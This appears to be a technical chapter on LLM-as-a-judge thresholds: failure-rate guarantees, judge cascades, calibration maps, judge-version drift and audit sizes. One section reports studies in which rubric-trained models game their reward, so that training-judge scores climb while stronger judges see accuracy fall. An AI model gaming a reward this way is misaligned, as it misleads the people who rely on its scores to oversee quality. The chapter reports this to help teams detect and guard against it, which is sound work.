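*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a less demanding rule for the same kind of judge. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and its probabilities are averaged. Uncertainty is measured as the entropy of that average, which is highest when the average is 50 per cent. A judge that prefers whichever answer comes first gives conflicting probabilities in the two orders, so its average moves towards 50 per cent and its uncertainty rises.

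The rule then works like a budget. With a ceiling of 10 per cent, each correct accepted verdict in the labelled sample earns 0.1 and each wrong one costs 0.9. A threshold passes if the balance is at least 1, which is the same as requiring

$$\text{failures} + 1 \le \alpha \times \text{accepted verdicts}$$

The researchers choose the passing threshold with the highest coverage. In the invented data, a threshold of 0.8 passes with a 10 per cent ceiling because 71 is less than 75, although it failed under the binomial bound.

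The two methods give different answers because they offer different guarantees. Jung and colleagues limit the chance that a team's sample leads it to a bad threshold. Badshah and colleagues limit the error rate averaged over all the samples a team might have drawn, so a team with an unlucky sample can end up above the ceiling. In Badshah and colleagues' main tests with a 10 per cent ceiling, the average error rate over 1,000 random splits was between 9.7 and 9.9 per cent, so many individual splits were probably above the ceiling.

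The theorem behind the rule is also too broad, because it requires only that the labelled cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose the judge's uncertainty has nothing to do with whether it is right, and 12 per cent of its verdicts are wrong. Then, at any threshold, an average of 12 per cent of the accepted verdicts will be wrong, which is above the 10 per cent ceiling. The rule can still accept some verdicts, because ten correct verdicts are enough to pass, and the ten least uncertain verdicts in the sample will all be correct 28 per cent of the time. The rule therefore also needs a signal that ranks errors well enough. The signal in the experiments ranked errors better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.685 and 0.822 in the main tests.

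### Two thresholds and a million combinations

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, returned to the binomial bound for judges that decide whether a factual answer is correct. The judge first relies on what it learned in training. If its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, it reads three web search results and tries again. If its uncertainty then exceeds a second threshold, it abstains.

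The search step can greatly increase coverage, the share of verdicts that can be accepted. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, searching raised the coverage of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with a 20 per cent ceiling from 5 to 74 per cent. Having the judge recheck its verdict without new evidence raised coverage only to 7 per cent.

The researchers calibrated on up to 1,500 labelled cases per dataset and averaged the results over random splits:

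| Labelled cases | Coverage on TriviaQA, 10% ceiling | Coverage on HotpotQA, 20% ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|
| 200 | 38% | 55% |
| 500 | 54% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 74% |
| 1,500 | 66% | 77% |

More labels tightened the bounds, so the judge could give more verdicts under the same ceiling. But with a 5 per cent ceiling on HotpotQA, it still couldn't give any, even with 1,500 labels.

These figures come from a search through all combinations of the two thresholds. With 1,000 labelled cases there can be a million combinations, but the bound is valid only for a pair chosen in advance. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report results with a Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 labels, the correction cut coverage on HotpotQA from 74 to 30 per cent, and on TriviaQA from 63 to 1 per cent. It is much stricter than necessary because neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same cases. Without the correction,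 the average error rate over 100 splits stayed below the ceiling, but that average doesn't show how often a single split exceeded it. A team could avoid most of the loss in coverage by listing a few threshold pairs before it looks at the labels.

### What a guarantee covers

All these guarantees apply to an average over new cases that resemble the labelled sample. They don't give the probability that a particular answer is correct. Like a calibration map, they can also hide differences between kinds of answer. If 80 per cent of accepted answers are calculations that fail 5 per cent of the time, and the rest are summaries that fail 25 per cent of the time, the overall failure rate is 9 per cent. That satisfies a 10 per cent ceiling even though a quarter of the summaries are wrong. To protect customers who ask for summaries, the team has to label enough summaries to compute a separate bound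 for that kind of answer.

The guarantee also depends on how the team defines a correct answer. In most of the experiments in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a small language model decided whether an answer matched the reference, so the ceiling limits disagreement with that model. On one set of questions, a 14-billion-parameter judge with a 15 per cent ceiling had 56 per cent coverage with these labels. Coverage fell to zero when answers had to match the reference word for word, because the stricter labels counted many of the judge's verdicts as errors.

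The guarantee covers only cases from the same source as the labelled sample, so it no longer applies if the workload changes, even if the threshold keeps working. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, and still met the target in more than 90 per cent of runs, but that is evidence only about those chatbots. Badshah and colleagues say that any change of task, answering model or judge requires a new calibration.

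### Using a rubric score as the signal

A team can use a rubric score instead of the judge's confidence in the fixed-order method. As with any failure ceiling, the score needs no calibration map. Badshah and colleagues leave rubric-based scoring to future work, and applying their guarantees to rubric scores changes several things that a team has to check.

The label must record whether the agent's answer was a failure. In the studies above, it records only whether the judge's verdict was right.

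The ranking then determines how many answers the team can accept. If high-scoring answers fail almost as often as low-scoring ones, the binomial method is still safe, but the test will usually stop at once and the team will have to escalate every answer.

The sample must also contain enough answers at the strictest threshold. Suppose the team starts at a perfect score and only 20 labelled answers have one. Even if none of them failed, the upper bound would be 13.9 per cent, and a test with a 10 per cent ceiling would end there. The team should choose a starting threshold that it expects at least 29 labelled answers to reach, and preferably many more, because with only 29 a single failure would end the test.

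Finally, the labelled cases have to be independent. If an agent writes a new rubric for each task, a badly written rubric can shift the scores of all the answers to that task. Three hundred answers to 30 tasks therefore contain less information than 300 answers to 300 tasks, and the binomial formula would give too low a bound. The labelled answers should come from separate tasks, with rubrics produced the same way as in daily use.

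### JEV's confidence and its errors

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how far a threshold on a judge's confidence can be trusted. The judge is JEV, the fast model from TypeSafe AI that chose actions for Wu and Lim's agent. It judges an answer by picking one of several allowed labels, and its confidence is the probability it gives to that label. A threshold of 0.9 in this study therefore applies to a label probability, not a rubric score.

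The researchers compared JEV with 16 other judges on 5,172 judgments. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra $12.18, so it would be worth using JEV for every case on which it is as reliable. RewardBench and JudgeBench again consist of answer pairs, while in HaluEval the judge checks an answer against supplied evidence. The accuracy figures below come from one call per case. For the other columns, JEV saw each pair in both orders and the researchers averaged its probabilities:

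| Benchmark | JEV correct | GPT-6 Astra correct | AUROC of JEV's confidence | JEV's error rate at confidence 0.9 or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RewardBench | 92.5% | 92.5% | 0.88 | 1.8% |
| JudgeBench | 78.6% | 93.1% | 0.73 | 5.7% |
| HaluEval | 87.3% | 88.4% | 0.83 | 6.9% |

Across the three benchmarks, JEV was right on 55.1 per cent of cases with a confidence below 0.6 and on 97.8 per cent of those with a confidence of 1. On cases with a confidence of 0.9 or more, it was about as accurate as GPT-6 Astra (94.7 against 94.4 per cent). Below 0.9, JEV was less accurate than GPT-6 Astra (67.7 against 75.0 per cent), so escalating these cases can help.

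On JudgeBench, 7 of 123 verdicts were wrong, which is an error rate of 5.7 per cent with an upper bound of about 10 per cent. The measured error rate on HaluEval is probably too high, because many of the benchmark's labels are wrong. In a sample of 240 answers, JEV appeared to make 30 errors, but only 10 remained after people corrected the labels.

When the researchers reversed the order of the two answers, JEV's verdict changed in 95 of 1,850 pairs. Its confidence was 0.9 or more in only 3 of those 95.

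Escalation can't correct an error that both judges make. When JEV's confidence was 1, it and GPT-6 Astra were both right or both wrong in all but 2 of 2,332 cases. Li and colleagues point to a similar result in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which tested JEV on rubric criteria. Three cheap language models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, so sending its uncertain verdicts to them saved money but was hardly more accurate than using the best single judge. In the same study, when the language models graded whole rubrics at once, eight differences between them and JEV looked statistically significant, but only three remained after correcting for the number of tests.

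### Where JEV's confidence fails

JEV's confidence did not help identify its errors when it had to judge prose without a reference. On 200 general chatbot responses, JEV agreed with human labels about false content 53.5 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.498, about chance, so no threshold could separate its errors from its correct verdicts. Escalating to GPT-5.4 would not have solved the problem, because it agreed with the labels only 56.0 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 0.96.

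Misleading style made JEV's confidence less informative, but still useful. RM-Bench presents the same content in plainer and more elaborate versions. JEV was right 85.4 per cent of the time when both answers had the same style, and 76.6 per cent when the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell only from 91.8 to 90.1 per cent. The AUROC of JEV's confidence fell from 0.839 to 0.764. At a confidence of 0.9 or more, JEV's error rate was 7.9 per cent when the wrong answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5 per cent when the right answer was. A threshold of 0.99 would have matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on the pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer, but would have escalated 76 per cent of them.

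The researchers also tried to correct JEV's probabilities with temperature scaling, a calibration map with a single adjustable number. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. They fitted it on small labelled sets, with 64 pairs for RewardBench and 32 for JudgeBench, and measured the log loss on other cases:

| Benchmark | Fitted temperature | Log loss before | Log loss after |
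|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RewardBench | 0.65 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| JudgeBench | 2.15 | 0.449 | 0.475 |
| HaluEval | 4.45 | 0.496 | 0.304 |

The correction helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other two, even though each benchmark had its own temperature. A team with a few dozen labels can easily make its probabilities worse this way.

### A threshold fixed in advance

Li and colleagues then built a cascade that accepts JEV's verdict if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a stronger judge. They used 96 labelled pairs to choose the threshold that accepted the most verdicts while losing at most two percentage points of accuracy compared with the stronger judge alone. This limits the loss relative to full escalation but doesn't cap the accepted failure rate.

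With GPT-6 Astra as the stronger judge, the rule chose 0.9. The researchers had fixed the rule before they looked at any results on the 1,610 test pairs:

| Test pairs | Escalated | Cascade correct | GPT-6 Astra alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 24.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 64.8% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 31.5% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |

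The escalated pairs contained 85 per cent of JEV's errors. The cascade could beat GPT-6 Astra on RewardBench because each judge was right on some pairs that the other got wrong.

The same rule failed when GPT-5.6 Sol was the stronger judge. The rule set the threshold at 0.7, which gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench, more than twice the permitted loss. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from JudgeBench, too few to reveal the problem.

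### About a hundred local labels

To find out how often such failures occur, the researchers drew 2,000 random sets of labelled pairs from the two benchmarks, chose a threshold on each, and tested it on the remaining pairs. When they relied on the measured loss, the cascade with GPT-6 Astra lost more than two points in 40 to 50 per cent of draws, however many labels they used. More labels didn't help because the rule picks the cheapest threshold within the limit, so the loss tends to be right at the limit. The labelled sets were also mostly RewardBench pairs, for which a low threshold is safe.

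They then replaced the measured loss with a lower confidence bound. For each labelled case $i$, let $d_i$ be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. With $\bar d$ for the average, $s_d$ for the standard deviation and $n$ for the number of labels, a threshold passes if

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02$$

With about 100 labels, this cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45 per cent to about 5 per cent. Choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark cut the risk to 0.6 per cent. These figures assume that future cases come from the same pool as the labelled ones.

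The formula can be too lenient with small samples. If the cascade and the stronger judge are right and wrong on exactly the same labelled cases, $s_d$ is zero and the threshold passes even with ten labels. The exact binomial bound is stricter. After 100 cases in which the cascade never loses to the stronger judge, the upper bound on its loss rate is still 3.0 per cent, and lowering that to 2 per cent takes 149 such cases. The cascade may also win some cases, which would offset the losses, but a team that wants a firm limit should use the binomial bound as well.

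Finally, Li and colleagues ran the whole procedure on two new sets of pairs, again with a plan fixed in advance and 100 labels for each set. JEV was much weaker than GPT-6 Astra on both, so the rule gave strict thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. On the 570 remaining pairs, the cascade and GPT-6 Astra were both 90.2 per cent accurate, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference between them was 0.7 points either way. JEV alone was 76.1 per cent accurate. The cascade escalated 74 per cent of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. A threshold of 0.9, carried over from the earlier benchmarks, would have saved 38 per cent and lost about half a point of accuracy.

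## What makes a validated threshold stop working?

A threshold passes its test for one agent, one judge, one way of writing rubrics and one mix of tasks. If any of these changes, the accepted failure rate can change too. By Bayes' rule, that rate depends on how often the agent fails and on what shares of its wrong and correct answers reach the threshold. A weaker agent or harder tasks make failures more common. Failures that look more like good answers reach the threshold more often. A more lenient judge lets more wrong and more correct answers through. For the 1,000 invented answers and a threshold of 0.8, the effects could look like this:

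| What changes | Answers accepted | Accepted failure rate | Escalated answers that fail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 750 | 9.3% | 64% |
| The agent fails 50% of the time instead of 23% | 594 | 25.6% | 86% |
| Twice as many failures reach 0.8 | 820 | 17.1% | 50% |
| The judge scores every answer 0.1 higher | 900 | 16.1% | 85% |
| The judge scores every answer 0.1 lower | 500 | 4.0% | 42% |

A harsher judge makes the accepted answers safer, but it doubles the number of reviews.

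### A new agent model

A new agent model changes both how often answers are wrong and how the wrong ones score. These changes can have opposite effects on the failure rate among accepted answers, because a stronger agent fails less often but, as the coding study found, its failures score closer to its successes. Suppose a better agent fails on 15 per cent of tasks instead of 23, but 70 per cent of its failures reach 0.8. Out of 1,000 answers, the threshold then accepts about 856, of which 105 are wrong. The failure rate among accepted answers rises from 9.3 to 12.3 per cent.

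### Training the agent on the rubric

Developers also use rubric scores to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a task, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training therefore reinforces anything that raises the score, including things the judge wrongly rewards. Scores can then rise faster than correctness, so more incorrect answers reach the threshold and the failure rate measured during validation no longer applies.

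Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At regular checkpoints, three stronger models checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly started to mark as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend.

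But the stronger judge couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges that assessed overall quality without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

In a longer run, Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics and tested it on a separate set of health questions. The score from the judge used in training rose to 72 per cent. The score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 steps and then fell, so the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points.

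The stronger judge may be too harsh, but Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias can't make one score fall while the other rises. Neither study used correctness labels, so neither can give the accepted failure rate at a particular threshold.

Yang and colleagues also tried leaving out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points when all were used. The method slows the decline but doesn't stop it, so a team still has to retest the threshold after training.

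### A rewritten rubric or prompt

Changing the rubric or the judge's instructions changes the scores, even if the agent's answers stay the same. In the coding study, generating a new rubric for the same task moved scores by about 0.11. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested smaller edits by giving 25 judges 880 items, each with two instructions that differed only in wording. On all four kinds of task, the judges agreed with themselves less when the wording changed than when they got the identical prompt twice.

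*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reversed the order of a rubric's criteria or reworded them without changing their meaning. Results tended to shift more for scoring methods that relied directly on the rubric's text than for methods that adjusted the scores afterwards. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a prompt with reordered rubric items as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test.

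A deliberate change to a criterion can also have too little effect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,000 health conversations in which the researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion and kept the answer the same. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8 per cent of cases with answers from Gemma and 32.2 per cent with answers from LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty. Still, a team that tightens a criterion shouldn't assume that the judge will apply the new version.

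### A new judge version

A team might expect a newer judge to be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this with three pairs of open models, which scored the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. They measured the average shift in standard deviations, and also how much of the top-scoring 30 per cent changed:

| Judge change | Average shift | Top 30% that changed |
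|---|---|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The main problem, which isn't visible in the Mistral average, is that the new version gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific justification for each one. The fault depended on the task, since the same version's scores still separated good work from bad in code reviews.

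Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change. If all scores move but keep their order, a new calibration map or threshold can correct the shift. If the order changes, no map from old scores to new ones can restore it, so the team has to score the answers again and repeat the test. If most answers get the same score, no threshold will work and the team shouldn't use the new judge. Zhang and Yang propose about 200 trial gradings of known examples to tell which kind has occurred. They chose the cut-offs for this check after seeing some of their data, and have since tried it on only two more pairs of judges.

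Commercial judges also change between versions. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, all five version changes made the judge either harsher or more lenient, and the direction varied even within one model family. Agreement with human graders rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4 and fell when Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5.

### A different mix of tasks

A change in the mix of tasks can change the failure rate even if the agent and the judge stay the same. In the earlier example, 5 per cent of accepted calculations and 25 per cent of accepted summaries were wrong. If summaries grow from a fifth to half of the accepted answers, the overall failure rate rises from 9 to 15 per cent.

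A calibration map can fail for the same reason. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a map fitted on one kind of task works on another. They used eight domains: school maths, multiple-choice knowledge, finding answers in a text, yes/no questions, summaries, programming, common misconceptions, and questions that take several steps. Two small models each answered 40 questions per domain. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and scored the model's answer from 0 to 1 for correctness. Most of the correctness labels came from fixed rules, such as running the code or matching the final number.

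The 13 judges were eight small open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, four with 7 to 9 billion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each judge, Afrin and Shihab fitted maps in one domain and tested them in each of the others, which gave 1,176 transfers in all. They counted a transfer as harmful if the map made the Brier score worse than the judge's raw numbers did. These are the results for the eight small judges on one model's answers:

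| Probability for each answer | Average Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge's raw number | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling, fitted in another domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted in another domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted in all other domains together | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new domain | 0.243 | 9% |
| 50 per cent for every answer | 0.250 | – |

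The last row isn't part of the study but is a useful check. The raw numbers were so overconfident that a constant 50 per cent would have done much better, and almost as well as the best map. Much of the maps' apparent gain may therefore come from pulling extreme numbers towards the middle.

The results for the stronger judges are better evidence for calibrating with labels from the new domain. For the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another domain raised the average Brier score from 0.299 to 0.317 and did harm in 55 per cent of transfers. Fitting it on 16 labels from the new domain instead lowered the score to 0.181. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232 before calibration, 0.284 with a calibration map from another domain, and 0.180 with labels from the new one.

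### Why similar accuracy doesn't certify a transfer

A map can fail in a new domain even if the agent is right as often there as in the old one. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which half of the answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75. In the old domain these scores are perfectly calibrated, so 25 per cent of the low-scoring answers are correct and 75 per cent of the high-scoring ones. In the new domain the two percentages are swapped. Half of all answers are still correct, but every probability is wrong by 50 percentage points, and a team using a threshold of 0.5 would accept mostly wrong answers.

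A large gap isn't proof of failure either, because the average score may have moved with the accuracy. With $\pi$ for the share of correct answers, $\mu$ for the average probability from the map, and subscripts for the old and new domains, they prove that

$$\text{calibration error in new domain} \ge |\pi_{new}-\pi_{old}| - |\mu_{new}-\mu_{old}| - |\pi_{old}-\mu_{old}|$$

Suppose a map is right on average in the old domain, where accuracy and the average probability are both 77 per cent. If accuracy falls to 60 per cent in the new domain but the average probability falls only to 72, the map must be off by at least 12 points there. If the average probability also falls to 60, the formula gives zero, but the individual probabilities may still be wrong.

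In the experiments, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25 (95 per cent interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it was only 0.09 on the second model's answers. Afrin and Shihab also turned the formula into a statistical test to reject bad maps, but in simulations with 1,024 labels per domain it rejected only 12.8 per cent of them.

Reweighting the old labels to resemble the new domain didn't help, because the questions had too little in common. More generally, unlabelled answers can't show what share of them are correct. If every new answer has the same score, 25 or 75 per cent of them might be correct, and any single estimate is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of these cases.

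Each test in the study used only 24 answers, the models that wrote them were very small, and the judges gave one overall number instead of a rubric score. The results support collecting local labels, but they don't show that 16 labels are enough to set a threshold. A threshold can also stop working when the map from scores to probabilities changes. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling fitted on other domains and kept the threshold at 0.5, the share of answers accepted fell from 74 to 37 per cent.

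### Right overall, wrong for a subgroup

A judge that overrates long answers and underrates short ones can still be calibrated over a whole workload, because the errors cancel out. Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be right within every group as well as overall. In *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), the bias for a group $g$ is the largest average error in any band $I$ of stated probabilities:

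$$\text{bias}_g = \max_I \big|\,E[\,Y - p \mid \text{group } g,\ p \in I\,]\,\big|$$

Here $p$ is the judge's probability that people prefer the first of two answers, and $Y$ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The method, CallM, starts from that probability and a numerical summary of how the two texts differ. An algorithm called MCGrad then uses labelled pairs to search for groups in which the probabilities are too high or too low, and corrects those probabilities. Nobody has to list the groups in advance, but the researchers also tested a version given information about which answer was longer, which came first, and whether either came from the judge's own model family.

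The main judge was Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta. The table gives the calibration error for groups defined by answer length, as a percentage, for the worst group in each data set:

| Data set | Labelled pairs | Before | CallM | CallM, groups named |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PKU | 73,900 | 22.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 16.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
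| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

CallM had a lower group error than Platt or temperature scaling in all 14 combinations of data set and type of bias. Those two methods apply a single map to all answers, so they can't correct errors in opposite directions. CallM also raised accuracy, for example from 63 to 69 per cent on PKU. It can do this because it uses more information than the score alone.

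The gains were small on MT-Bench, and few teams have tens of thousands of labels. The guarantee also weakens for rare groups and for errors that the numerical summary doesn't capture. The labels record which of two answers people preferred, so the method would need a new test before being used to predict whether a single answer is correct. A team with few labels can name the groups it cares about and measure each one.

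### What an audit of 100 answers can detect

A team can detect a rise in accepted failures, whatever the cause, by picking accepted answers at random and having an expert label them. Suppose it audits 100 answers accepted at the threshold of 0.8. If the failure rate is still 9.3 per cent, the expert should find about nine failures, but will often find more by chance. At that rate, the probability of finding 14 or more is 8.2 per cent, and the probability of finding 15 or more is 4.5 per cent. With the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms, the team needs at least 15 failures to conclude that the rate has risen.

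| True accepted failure rate | Expected failures in 100 | Chance of finding 15 or more |
|---|---:|---:|
| 9.3% (unchanged) | 9 | 4.5% |
| 14.0% (up by half) | 14 | 43% |
| 18.7% (doubled) | 19 | 86% |

An audit of 100 answers misses a doubling of the failure rate about one time in seven, and it misses a 50 per cent rise more than half the time. With 400 answers, the limit is 48 failures, and the audit detects a 50 per cent rise about 89 per cent of the time.

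The calculation treats 9.3 per cent as the exact starting rate, although it is an estimate from a sample. If the true rate was already 11.3 per cent, the upper bound from the original test, there would be a 16 per cent chance of finding 15 or more failures even if nothing had changed. An alarm is therefore a reason to label more answers before changing the threshold.

Repeated audits also produce more false alarms. With a limit of 15, a team that audits every month has a 42 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the limit to 19 reduces that chance to under 3 per cent, but a single audit then detects a doubling only half the time.

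Random audits often miss rare failures. Seven of the ten severe failures in the invented data scored at least 0.8, and these seven made up less than 1 per cent of accepted answers. A random audit of 100 accepted answers would include none of them 39 per cent of the time. If there were twice as many, it would still include none 15 per cent of the time. The team needs extra audits of the kinds of answers where severe failures are likely, such as recommendations to spend more than $10,000.

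### Changes that require a new test

An audit reveals a problem only after the agent has delivered wrong answers. A team should therefore also list the changes that require a new test before the threshold goes back into use:

| Change | What it can alter | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model, instructions or tools | How often it fails and how failures score | New answers with new labels |
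| Training on the rubric | How failures score | New answers with new labels |
| New or reworded rubric | How the judge scores | Labelled answers, scored again |
| New judge version or prompt | How the judge scores | Labelled answers, scored again |
| New kinds of task or customer | How often it fails and how failures score | New answers with new labels |

A change of judge or rubric takes less work to test because it doesn't alter whether an old answer was correct. The team can keep its labels and rescore the same answers with the new judge or rubric, if those answers still represent the current workload.

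The list can't cover changes that nobody announces, such as an update to a judge that a company runs as an online service. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes using an anchor set to detect these changes. An anchor set is a fixed collection of human-labeled answers that the current judge keeps rescoring. The agent can't affect these answers, so a change in their scores must come from the judge.

The method works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The stake grows when the relation between the scores and the human labels drifts from the original, and the method raises an alarm when the stake is large enough. If nothing has changed, each bet is fair on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake is at most 5 per cent, however often the team checks. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new score, gave a false alarm in 75 per cent of the runs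 in which nothing had changed. The betting method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the monitored system.

Anchors can't show that the agent has become worse, and they may exaggerate a change in the judge if they don't resemble real work. Zhang and Yang's Gemma judge became 0.30 standard deviations stricter on specially chosen anchors but only 0.11 on the wider set of proposals.

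### Separate thresholds and reviewers' findings

If a team sets a separate threshold for each workload, a change in the mix of workloads no longer changes the failure rate within each one. In Li's simulations, monitoring each topic separately could also detect a mild drop in quality on one topic, which pooled monitoring never detected. Subasic and colleagues found that no calibration map worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own rubric, and they recommend a separate map for each task or rubric.

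Each workload needs its own labels. Even with no failures, the binomial bound requires 29 labelled accepted answers per workload to put a 10 per cent ceiling on the failure rate. A team with 20 small workloads will have to combine similar ones or escalate everything in those it can't test.

Reviewers already check every escalated answer, so their findings require no extra checking. A sudden change in the share of escalated answers that turn out to be wrong is a good reason for an audit, but a fall in that share can occur even when the agent hasn't improved. In the table at the start of this section, the accepted failure rate nearly doubles when twice as many failures reach 0.8, yet the share of escalated answers that are wrong falls from 64 to 50 per cent, which makes the agent seem to have improved.

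Reviewers' findings on the escalated answers may also hardly change, even when the threshold accepts many more wrong answers. Suppose the agent now fails on 30 per cent of tasks, and 44 per cent of its failures reach the threshold. The threshold still accepts 750 of 1,000 answers, and reviewers find that 67 per cent of the escalated answers are wrong, compared with 64 per cent before. But the number of wrong answers accepted rises from 70 to 132.
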